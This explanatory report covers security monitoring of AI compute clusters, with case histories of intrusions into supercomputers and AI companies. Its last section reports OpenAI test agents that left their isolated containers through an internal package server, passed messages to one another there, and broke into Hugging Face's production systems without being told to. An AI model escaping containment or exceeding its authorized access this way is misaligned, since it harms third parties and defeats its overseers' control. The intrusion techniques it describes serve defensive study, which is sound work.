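# Security operations and intrusion detection for AI compute environments

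## How an AI cluster is built and what a security operations team does

An AI cluster is a group of servers, from a handful to tens of thousands, that work together on one computation over a fast network. Developers use clusters to train large AI models, and most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that the model learns. Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and some knowledge of the model's design can run the model. Security operations is the work of watching a cluster for intruders, investigating what looks wrong and responding to it. The team that does this work is called a security operations center, or SOC.

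Weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models announced in 2023. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words.

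The design of AI clusters comes from scientific supercomputing, or high-performance computing. *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes high-performance computing systems as fundamental infrastructure for training large AI models. An earlier NIST publication, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), is the most useful guide to how a cluster is laid out. It divides a cluster into four zones for access, management, computing and data storage. The publication mainly addresses shared research machines. A company's training cluster usually has fewer unrelated groups of users and relies more on cloud services, but its parts are much the same.

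### The path of a training job

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 500 nodes, or servers, in a cluster. She starts at a login node, the machine through which users enter the cluster. It is in the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks, so password guessing and stolen credentials threaten this zone first. Many people share a login node, and one user can often see which commands the others run. Otherwise, it works much like a company server, and Guo and colleagues note that general IT security tools can protect it.

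She uses the login node to submit a job, which is a program together with a request for resources. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes queues the request until 500 nodes are free, then starts her program on each of them. The scheduler runs on servers in the management zone. It needs extensive privileges because it starts programs for every user, and an intruder who takes control of it may acquire those privileges.

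The GPU nodes do the computing. Some have no disks and depend on remote storage. Jobs often run on bare metal, meaning directly on the hardware without a virtual machine. They may also be packaged in containers, which bundle an application with the software libraries it needs. Containers are convenient for researchers, but some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents.

During training, the nodes must constantly exchange intermediate results, and an ordinary office network would be slow enough to leave the GPUs idle. Clusters therefore have a second, much faster network, commonly InfiniBand or a specialized form of Ethernet. Both can support remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which data moves between the memories of two machines without passing through either operating system. This saves time, but it also hides the data from the many security tools that monitor activity and enforce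 rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The job reads its training data from a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once, at up to terabytes per second. The job also periodically writes a checkpoint there, which is a copy of the weights, often with the optimizer's state, from which training can resume after a failure. Some clusters add a burst buffer, a layer of fast storage that absorbs each checkpoint before it moves to the file system. Parallel file systems are usually scratch space, and administrators may delete old files to keep them fast. Checkpoints worth keeping therefore go to an archive or to object storage, a service common in clouds that stores each file under a name and delivers it over the network on request. By the end of a long run, copies of the weights may exist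 in several places.

Administrators reach all these machines over a separate management network. Most servers contain a small controller that works independently of the main processor and operating system and lets an administrator switch off a frozen machine or install a new operating system remotely. The management zone also collects logs from the whole cluster and forwards the relevant ones to the security team. An intruder who enters this zone may be able to reach both the machines and the records of what happened on them.

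When training ends, the finished model leaves through a data transfer node, a machine for moving large files in and out. Many sites put this node in a separate network segment with its own security rules, called a Science DMZ, and leave out the conventional firewall because inspecting every packet would slow transfers. Data can also leave through the login nodes or, on some clusters, through a proxy, a server that machines on the private network use to fetch software from the internet.

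### How a cluster differs from an office network

A security tool on a cluster cannot treat unfamiliar code as a sign of attack, even though a program nobody has seen before would be suspicious on an office laptop. The cluster exists to run arbitrary code for its users. Researchers write their own software, recompile it to make it faster, share it with other teams and download dozens of open-source packages. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining application that depends on 150 other pieces of software.

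The nodes also trust one another more than most office machines do. In most cluster file systems, each node's operating system enforces the rules about who may read which file. An intruder who becomes root (the administrator account, with unlimited rights) on one node controls that enforcement. Depending on the configuration, root on a single compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster. An outside machine that attaches to the file system gains complete control of its data.

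The volume of data also makes a cluster harder to defend. Cluster storage holds petabytes, sometimes exabytes, and RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes in 2024. A terabyte leaving an office network overnight would be suspicious, but on a cluster the same transfer may be a colleague moving a dataset. Malware scanners built for single machines are also too slow for a petabyte of files, and a scan can slow running jobs.

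Security software slows some jobs, and the lost computing time costs money. If a monitoring tool lengthens a $200 million training run by 2%, it costs about $4 million in computing alone. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only as long as it does not significantly slow the system down. They recommend measuring how much each tool slows the system before deciding whether that is acceptable, and using different controls for different kinds of node.

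### From event to incident

A SOC works with telemetry, the records and measurements that machines, networks and programs emit about their own activity. The terms event, incident and alert are easy to confuse. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or one that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. An alert is a notice, usually automatic, that certain events deserve a look. Most events never produce an alert, and many alerts turn out to concern harmless activity.

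Two methods produce most alerts. Signature detection compares events with descriptions of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address that a criminal group has used. A match is strong evidence of an attack, but this method misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks because it flags departures from a model of normal behavior, such as the hours when an account is usually active or the amount of data a node usually sends. It also flags harmless changes, such as a researcher changing her habits before a deadline, and these are common on a cluster because researchers regularly run new experiments.

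An alert might begin with an intruder who has stolen a researcher's credentials. At 2:40 a.m., the intruder opens a session on a login node from a network the researcher's account has never used. Twenty minutes later, a program running under the account reads the checkpoints of a project the researcher does not belong to.

Two sensors have recorded this, the login node's authentication log and, if administrators have enabled it, the file system's access log. Both records go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them together. Each record means little by itself, because researchers travel and colleagues share files. A correlation rule in the SIEM links the two by account and time and produces an alert.

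The analyst on duty then triages the alert, quickly checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. This might involve telephoning the researcher. If the researcher was asleep at 2:40, the analyst declares an incident. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the asset, how far the activity has progressed and the chance of recovery, rather than handle them in order of arrival. An incident involving checkpoints of an unreleased model would rank near the top.

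To investigate, the team reconstructs the sequence of events, including how the intruder obtained the credentials, which machines the account touched, and whether any data left. The team also has to look for the same traces on machines that nobody suspects yet. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the team skips this search or does it superficially, the intrusion may continue elsewhere indefinitely.

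Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. Here the team could disable the account, end its sessions and block outgoing traffic from the transfer nodes. A team sometimes waits and watches instead, because an intruder who does not know about the investigation reveals more, but the intruder may reach more systems in the meantime. Containment can also disrupt work on a cluster, because isolating a group of nodes can halt a training job that occupies thousands of GPUs.

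The team then removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores normal operation by rebuilding nodes from clean copies, changing passwords and closing the hole that let the intruder in. Nelson and colleagues say it may be necessary to replace the hardware itself if the intruder is very sophisticated and its methods remain partly unknown. These steps do nothing about a copy of the weights that has already left the cluster, so detection in the first twenty minutes is much more useful than detection the following week.

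### Who the attackers are

How good a SOC has to be depends on which attackers it faces. AI developers and policymakers describe this using terms from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five levels of attacker, called operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions and applies the same scale to protecting research ideas.

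| Attacker level | Effort comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Security level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
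| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Insiders fit the scale badly because a disgruntled employee has a valid account but not ten colleagues or a million dollars. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against other OC3 attackers, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 and OC5 differ in frequency as well as in money. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

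To define its security levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each level of attacker. Each security level corresponds to a level of attacker, and RAND placed each countermeasure, roughly, at the lowest level where the attacker could plausibly use the method it counters. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. The levels are benchmarks for calibration, not a compliance standard, although later standards build on them.

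The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this uncertainty. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. RAND's later publication *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that secure facilities for running finished models are feasible with proven technology, though they would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

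### What RAND recommends on monitoring and copies

The monitoring requirements grow stricter with each level. SL1 requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when. SL2 requires a record of every sensitive interaction, including changes to code that can reach the weights, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits. SL3 adds staff who inspect a sample of these interactions and software that checks for anomalies such as jumps in throughput or unusually long connections. It also adds honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake set of weights that no employee has reason to open, though many of the experts doubted that honeypots work.

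SL4 changes anomaly detection by requiring the system to match every communication to one of a small set of well-understood uses. Anything else raises an alert that stays open until someone explains it. Hardware must also make the logs impossible to edit, for instance by sending them over a one-way link to an isolated network. An intruder with full control of the monitored machines could then stop sending records but could not rewrite the old ones.

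These measures protect the weights only if every copy is monitored. RAND considers it critical, starting at SL2, to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, because many other protections depend on it. The organization must either use technical controls to prevent copies elsewhere or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed locations, on machines that are not used for less secure work, and researchers cannot make additional copies for themselves. Each authorized copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people may have the ability to make one.

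An ordinary training cluster falls far short of this. It repeatedly writes checkpoints to a shared file system, where their protection depends on the operating system of every attached node. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally, fail its SL3 rules because they give the user the full weights. Its experts also disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

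## Intrusions into supercomputing centers

Intruders have been breaking into research supercomputers for more than twenty years. These machines are laid out much like AI training clusters. Public institutions run most of them and have to answer to ministries and outside users when something goes wrong, so these break-ins are better documented publicly than attacks on AI companies.

### Intrusion, misuse and claims of theft

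An intrusion is access to a system by someone who is not authorized to use it, or who bypasses a control to exceed their authorization. Logging in with a stolen password is an intrusion, even though the login looks ordinary.

Authorized users can also misuse supercomputers without breaking in. In 2014, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used his own accounts to mine bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing time to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

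An account's owner and an intruder might run exactly the same mining program, so an analyst who finds it still has to establish who was using the account. If it was the owner, suspending the account may be enough. If it was an intruder, the team has to find out how the intruder got the password and what other accounts the intruder holds.

A claim of theft is weaker evidence than either. The person claiming to have copied a center's data is often trying to sell it and so has a reason to exaggerate, while the center has a reason to keep quiet. A sample of genuine files proves only that this person has those files. They may have no others, and the files may have come from a user's laptop rather than from the center.

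Most of the confirmed cases involve SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection. Users prove their identity with a password or a pair of keys. The public key is stored on the remote machine, and the user keeps the private key in a file. Unless the user encrypts that file with a passphrase, anyone who copies it can log in as that user. Researchers often have accounts at several centers and keep a private key at one center to log in to the next, so an intruder who controls the first center may be able to enter the second.

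### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

From late 2003 until early 2005, an intruder using the name Stakkato broke into hundreds of supercomputing sites, universities and companies around the world. That count comes from Leif Nixon of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, who wrote a history of the case. The American targets included NASA's Ames Research Center and TeraGrid, a network linking supercomputers at several US research centers.

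The intruder used nearly the same method each time. He or she logged in with a stolen password, used an unpatched flaw in the operating system to become root, and then replaced the machine's SSH program with an altered copy that worked normally but also recorded the passwords people typed into it. When a researcher connected from that machine to another center, the intruder obtained her password for that center too. SSH's encryption didn't prevent this, because the altered program captured the password before encrypting it.

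The intruder mainly stole passwords, but in May 2004 also took source code for IOS, Cisco's router operating system, and part of it later appeared on a Russian website. By then the victims knew about the campaign. Stanford University had warned of a series of break-ins on its Unix machines in April 2004, and the TeraGrid centers were dealing with theirs that spring, but the intrusions continued for most of another year. A center that had cleaned its own machines could be broken into again with a password stolen elsewhere.

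In 2009, a US grand jury indicted a 21-year-old Swede over the Cisco and NASA intrusions, and American prosecutors later handed the case to Sweden. He would have been 16 when the intrusions took place. If the charge was right, someone near the bottom of RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by money and staff, got into some of the best-known research centers in the world. Stolen passwords can let an attacker do this without much of either.

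### The European shutdowns of May 2020

On May 11, 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed it to users after discovering an attack on its login nodes. The same day, the organization that coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced that it had taken five clusters offline. Within a week, centers in Munich, Jülich, Dresden and Switzerland had also cut off outside access.

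The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing sites, found that the intruders were moving from one victim to the next with stolen SSH credentials. Some of the logins came from research networks in Poland and China. At a center with users in many countries, such logins are easy to mistake for ordinary collaboration. Investigators at several sites found two hidden files in a system directory meant for fonts. One gave the intruders root privileges and the other removed traces from the logs. Cado Security thought the intruders had probably first gained root through a known flaw in the Linux kernel.

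EGI described two sets of incidents that spring and said that they might or might not be connected. In one, the intruders ran cryptocurrency mining software on some machines and used others to relay the traffic. At one site, the software ran only at night. EGI listed the purpose of the other set as unknown. Many news stories described the whole wave as an attempt to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, but mining may not explain the attack on ARCHER.

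To recover, ARCHER's operators invalidated every user's passwords and SSH keys, because they could not tell which ones the intruders held. The machine was unavailable for more than a week.

### Kobalos

In February 2021, the security company ESET described Kobalos, small and unusually sophisticated malware that it had found on research clusters in Europe, among other places. Intruders had been using it since at least 2019. ESET could not establish how they first got in, though some victims were running old software with known flaws.

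Kobalos was usually embedded in the SSH server, the program that accepts logins. It stayed inactive until it received a connection with a particular technical feature, then gave the intruder control of the machine. Because it used the SSH server's existing network port, a check for unexpected open ports would have missed it. On most of the infected machines, ESET also found an altered SSH program that recorded passwords, a technique Stakkato had used more than fifteen years earlier.

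The intruders activated the malware with a specially made connection, and infected machines answered such a connection differently from clean ones. ESET used this difference to scan the internet for victims and warned those it found, so those centers learned of the intrusion from outsiders. ESET saw no cryptocurrency mining and could not determine what the intruders wanted. The malware did not slow anyone's jobs, so administrators had little reason to look for it.

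### A user server in Tokyo

A supercomputing center also has to protect the ordinary machines that handle its accounts. *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), a notice from the University of Tokyo's computing center (東京大学情報基盤センター), describes an intrusion into a temporary server that managed users of HPCI, the network through which Japanese universities and institutes share their supercomputers. The intruder had administrator access to the server from September 15 to October 5, 2021.

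The server held about 400 user IDs with encrypted passwords, the same details for three administrators, and 63 internet addresses from which users had connected during those three weeks. It held no scientific data. The university isolated the server, moved its work to a more secure one and asked the affected users to change their passwords. Ten days after the intrusion ended, the university had found no further harm.

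### The Tianjin claim

In February 2026, a seller using the name FlamingChina posted samples of what it described as more than 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, including military research. The seller told a researcher that it had entered through a compromised VPN and copied the data out through many separate machines over about six months.

The samples are the best evidence for the claim. Specialists who examined them for CNN thought they looked like material such a center would hold. But CNN could not verify where the samples came from, and the account of the break-in comes from the person selling the data.

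The volume can at least be checked for plausibility. Stealing ten petabytes in six months (8 × 10¹⁶ bits in about 15.8 million seconds) would require an average rate of about 5 gigabits per second around the clock, or roughly 55 terabytes a day. Copying for only eight hours each night would require about 15 gigabits per second.

Neither rate is impossible. Large research centers often have outside connections of 100 gigabits per second, and a steady 5 gigabits per second would use a twentieth of one. Spreading the transfer over many machines would make each connection look small, but anyone comparing the center's monthly outbound traffic could still have seen the total. The thief would also have needed storage equivalent to 500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A much smaller theft would explain the samples equally well. Access to some of the center's data is therefore plausible, but the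 only evidence for the figure of 10 petabytes is the seller's claim.

### Lengau and Fugaku, 2026

In May 2026, intruders breached Lengau, the cluster of South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing. Lengau could perform about one quadrillion calculations per second when it opened in 2016. Japan's Fugaku, the next supercomputer breached in 2026, is more than 400 times as fast.

Fugaku belongs to the research institute RIKEN and serves universities and companies throughout Japan. RIKEN published reports on the breach on November 16 and 20 and gave a further account to a government committee on December 3. Together, these accounts document the response almost hour by hour.

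The intruder entered on November 10 through a dashboard, a public web page that displayed Fugaku's operating status. A page like this gets its figures from the machines it describes, so its server may be connected to the internal network. The intruder used the page to reach the operations network, took control of several servers there, and planted or altered scripts on some of them.

RIKEN's first report listed repairing "the exploited software vulnerability" among its remedies. RIKEN has since corrected this, telling the committee that the intruder had exploited a combination of individual settings rather than a software flaw, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). Installing updates therefore would not have kept the intruder out, and a scanner that checks each program against a list of known flaws could have passed every machine.

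On November 5, Japan's national cybersecurity office had issued a general warning asking organizations to check what they exposed to the internet and minimize it, because attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI.

#### From suspicion to shutdown

The contractor that maintains Fugaku's operations system noticed suspicious traffic on November 12, according to *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (Jiji Press, 2026). The dwell time, from entry to detection, was about two days. This was short compared with the earlier cases, but the intruder remained active until November 13.

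*スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reproduces the timetable from RIKEN's first report. RIKEN confirmed the intrusion at 4:33 p.m. on November 13. It informed the science ministry at 8:59 p.m. and isolated the system the intruder had come through at 10:07 p.m., five and a half hours after confirmation. At 4:30 a.m. on November 14, it took Fugaku out of service and blocked all outside access.

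The intruder was found later that day to have taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers, the science minister told reporters on November 17. RIKEN replaced its administrative keys at 8:20 p.m. on November 14, almost 28 hours after confirming the intrusion. Blocking outside access that morning had made the stolen key harder to use from the internet, but it could not deal with anything the intruder had already left inside.

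RIKEN notified the other HPCI institutions at 10:51 a.m. on November 15 and emailed Fugaku's users at 4:18 p.m., about two days after confirming the intrusion. At the same time, it stopped all running and waiting jobs and disabled every user's login key. Posts on X mentioned the emails that day, according to the Xinhua report *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* (钱, 2026). RIKEN made its first public statement the next day.

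#### What the intruder took

The delay mattered because the intruder had been collecting credentials for supercomputers and cloud services outside RIKEN. Investigators found traces showing that someone had gathered and moved 430 of these credentials, such as SSH private keys, from users' home directories on Fugaku. Of the 430, 233 (54%) had no passphrase, so anyone who obtained them could use them immediately.

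RIKEN could not disable these keys by itself. Disabling a user's login key on Fugaku only blocks access to Fugaku, and a stolen key to a university cluster works until that university removes the matching public key. RIKEN therefore asked users to cancel their keys at each destination and have new ones issued. The intruder had already tried some of the keys to connect to other systems, but RIKEN did not identify those systems in its first two reports or say whether any attempt succeeded.

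The stolen keys also expose a gap in how the center divided responsibility. 理化学研究所計算科学研究センター's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), a paper on Fugaku's security, makes RIKEN responsible for the hardware, system software and network, and users responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials. This division is common, but a user who left a private key without a passphrase in her home directory was relying on RIKEN's network to protect it. When the network failed to do so, a third institution that had no part in the arrangement was put at risk.

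The intruder also reached personal information on 4,222 Fugaku users. RIKEN's first report listed names, email addresses and user IDs. The second added postal addresses, employers, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown. RIKEN found traces of this further access by reviewing its logs, partly with AI-assisted analysis, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). The first report described the data as stolen or possibly stolen. In the second, RIKEN said it would treat the data as leaked, although it had seen no misuse of the personal information.

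RIKEN was more reserved about research data. The intruder may have taken users' files, among other data. RIKEN said it had found no specific evidence that research results were taken, which does not establish that none were.

Attackers may also have stolen the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new cluster for developing scientific AI. Rikyu has 1,600 GPUs and had entered full operation only in October. Its users were exposed because their details were stored in the same authentication system as those of Fugaku's users.

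#### Reopening and precautions elsewhere

Fugaku was still out of service on December 5, three weeks after the shutdown. ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026) reports that RIKEN has switched off the public dashboard. Before reopening, RIKEN intends to separate its public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers, rearrange the network and add AI-based security measures. It is also reviewing how it divides emergency work with its maintenance contractor and plans an investigating committee with outside experts.

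At Fugaku's running cost of about 14 billion yen a year, three weeks of closure costs roughly 800 million yen (about $5 million). RIKEN will have saved part of that because an idle machine uses less electricity, but the figure excludes the value of the research that stopped.

Other centers had to assume that the intruder might target them next. Kyoto University turned on multi-factor authentication the day the breach became public, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026). Because this requires a second proof of identity, a stolen key alone would no longer be enough to enter its supercomputer. In the same report, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, asked whether RIKEN had properly separated its critical internal systems from those open to the internet. RIKEN's conditions for reopening suggest that it had not properly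 separated them.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Way in | What the intruder took or did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakkato, 2003–2005 | Stolen passwords, then unpatched flaws | Passwords for further sites; Cisco source code | Victims compared break-ins in spring 2004; intrusions continued into 2005 |
| European centers, 2020 | Stolen SSH credentials | Root access; Monero mining in some incidents, purpose unknown in others | Centers found the attacks and shut down within days of each other |
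| Kobalos, described in 2021 | Unknown | Control of machines; passwords | ESET scanned the internet and warned victims |
| University of Tokyo, 2021 | Under investigation when announced | Possibly about 400 user IDs and encrypted passwords | University announced it ten days after the access ended |
| Tianjin, 2026 (unproven) | Compromised VPN, by the seller's account | 10 petabytes, by the seller's account | The seller advertised the data |
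| Fugaku, 2026 | Public dashboard and a combination of settings | Administrator key, 430 user credentials, personal data | Contractor noticed suspicious traffic after two days |

In every confirmed case in the table, intruders used credentials to get in, stole them, or did both. A center's security therefore depends partly on the security of other centers where its users have accounts, and on its ability to detect when an intruder is using a valid credential. A company's training cluster has fewer outside users, which gives an intruder fewer chances to move between institutions, but any cluster has equivalents of Fugaku's dashboard and administrator key.

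Known incidents probably understate how often intruders steal files. Cryptocurrency mining uses processor time that other users want, and a seller has to advertise, but an intruder who copies files and leaves gives the victim much less to notice. ESET found the Kobalos victims only because the malware responded to a scan.

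## Intrusions into AI clusters and AI companies

Court records, security researchers and AI companies have documented several breaches at AI clusters and companies in detail. Some intruders hijack computing power, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Others steal secrets such as chip designs or source code, and some of these thieves are employees. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company without being told to.

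The signs a defender can notice differ across these cases. A miner can keep processors busy for weeks, an employee copying documents may move less than a megabyte a day, and a group of agents can make thousands of attempts in a weekend.

### Hijacked computing power: ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework that runs a program across many machines, and AI developers use it to train and run models. Users submit jobs to a Ray cluster through a web interface that requires no password, so anyone who can reach the interface can run any program on the cluster. This is convenient on a private network, but many owners have left their clusters exposed to the internet, where it is dangerous.

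*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two campaigns against exposed clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which uncovered both campaigns and sells protection against such attacks. In the first campaign, which Oligo observed in late 2023 and made public in March 2024, intruders compromised thousands of servers, mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets (mostly passwords and access keys) and copied data out of running AI workloads.

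The US National Vulnerability Database lists the weakness as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. Ray is designed to run the code that users submit, and the maintainers say it should be used only in a strictly controlled network, with security enforced outside the cluster. The dispute matters to a SOC because no corrected version of Ray exists. As at Fugaku, an organization can install every update and remain open to attack.

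By the time Oligo found the second campaign in November 2025, the number of Ray servers on the internet had grown from a few thousand during the first campaign to over 200,000, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, who put it at more than 230,000 in another passage. The researchers confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, so neither figure is a count of victims.

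The new intruders, who called themselves IronErn440, may have been active since September 2024, more than a year before Oligo described them. They mainly stole computing time but also looked for cloud credentials. They favored clusters with Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each. At that price, intruders who take over an eight-GPU server use roughly $580 to $770 of computing time a day at the owner's expense.

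#### How the miners stayed inconspicuous

The mining software counted the processors in a cluster and requested 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's jobs to continue. It gave its processes names similar to those of Linux components. It encrypted its traffic and used the same port as secure websites.

On at least one cluster, Ray's own dashboard also failed to show the GPU use, reporting 0% while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. This was apparently because the miner ran as a subprocess that the dashboard did not count. Comparing the dashboard with measurements from the GPUs themselves would have given an administrator a reason to investigate.

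The miners were not always well disguised. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found clusters running at 99% CPU capacity. Several criminal groups were competing for the same machines, stopping one another's miners and often the owners' jobs. A researcher whose job stops without explanation has seen evidence of the intrusion but may report it as a bug.

The intruders spread by using Ray's scheduler to start a job on every node. A rule that looks for unusual connections between nodes would probably have missed this, since the scheduler contacts all of them anyway. Outbound traffic offered a better clue, because infected machines fetched the latest version of the malware from GitLab every 15 minutes. Blocking GitLab would not have helped for long. GitLab removed the intruders' account on November 5, and by November 10 they were using GitHub instead. After another takedown on November 17, they opened a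 new repository the same day.

### Stolen secrets: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, already had access to the company's systems. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI chip technology and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he wanted the documents for a startup in China.

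Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied the documents into Apple's Notes app and then saved them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A tool that recognizes company files by their fingerprints would have missed the PDFs because each was a new file.

The volume of data would not have attracted attention either. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the 2,000 pages came to about 200 megabytes, or well under a megabyte a day over eleven months. One terabyte of model weights is 5,000 times as large. A limit on outgoing traffic that would stop a theft of weights could therefore allow years of document theft.

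According to the March 2024 indictment, Google detected Ding uploading more files in early December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads.

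The copying had gone unnoticed for about 19 months. Prosecutors at the trial said it lasted 18 months and ended in April 2023, which would put the start in late 2021 and the delay in detection at about two years. Google already held the records that revealed the theft. The alert in early December gave it a reason to search them, but it accepted Ding's explanation and lost about three weeks.

Ding's lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

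### A security test at OpenAI

An outsider can also obtain an employee's access. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to take over the accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News (2026). They first exploited a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum, then a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. They gained internal access less than 72 hours after they started looking.

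This was research, and nobody stole the code. The team showed it had access by making a harmless pull request (a proposed code change), then stopped and reported the flaws. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on September 1.

*Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the test began on July 23, though it did not become public until September. OpenAI was responding in July to a much larger incident, which it had disclosed two days before the test began. The help forum, like the public dashboard at Fugaku, looked peripheral but led to important systems.

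### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out long tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol was less involved.

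OpenAI gives its account of the events in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They used flaws in this server to reach the internet, and they left messages on it for one another. They then looked for solutions to their tasks at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. They entered its production systems using credentials that people had exposed online and flaws in its dataset-processing software.

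Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to the company's summary, which is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents reached much further into the infrastructure. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

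The two companies saw different parts of these events, as this timeline shows. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. | No attack yet |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of the package server. Responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and they take the server offline. | No attack yet |
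| July 7–8 | Security tests resume. Agents reach the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. | No attack yet |
| July 9 | No alert in OpenAI's timeline | First recovered action of the attack, at 2:28 a.m., on a third party's machine |
| July 11 | No alert | A production machine discloses credentials at 4:38 a.m. Agents run their first command at 4:07 p.m. |
| July 13 | No alert, although agents regain administrator access to the package server | Security staff cut off network access. The last recovered action is at 2:14 p.m. |
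| July 16–17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
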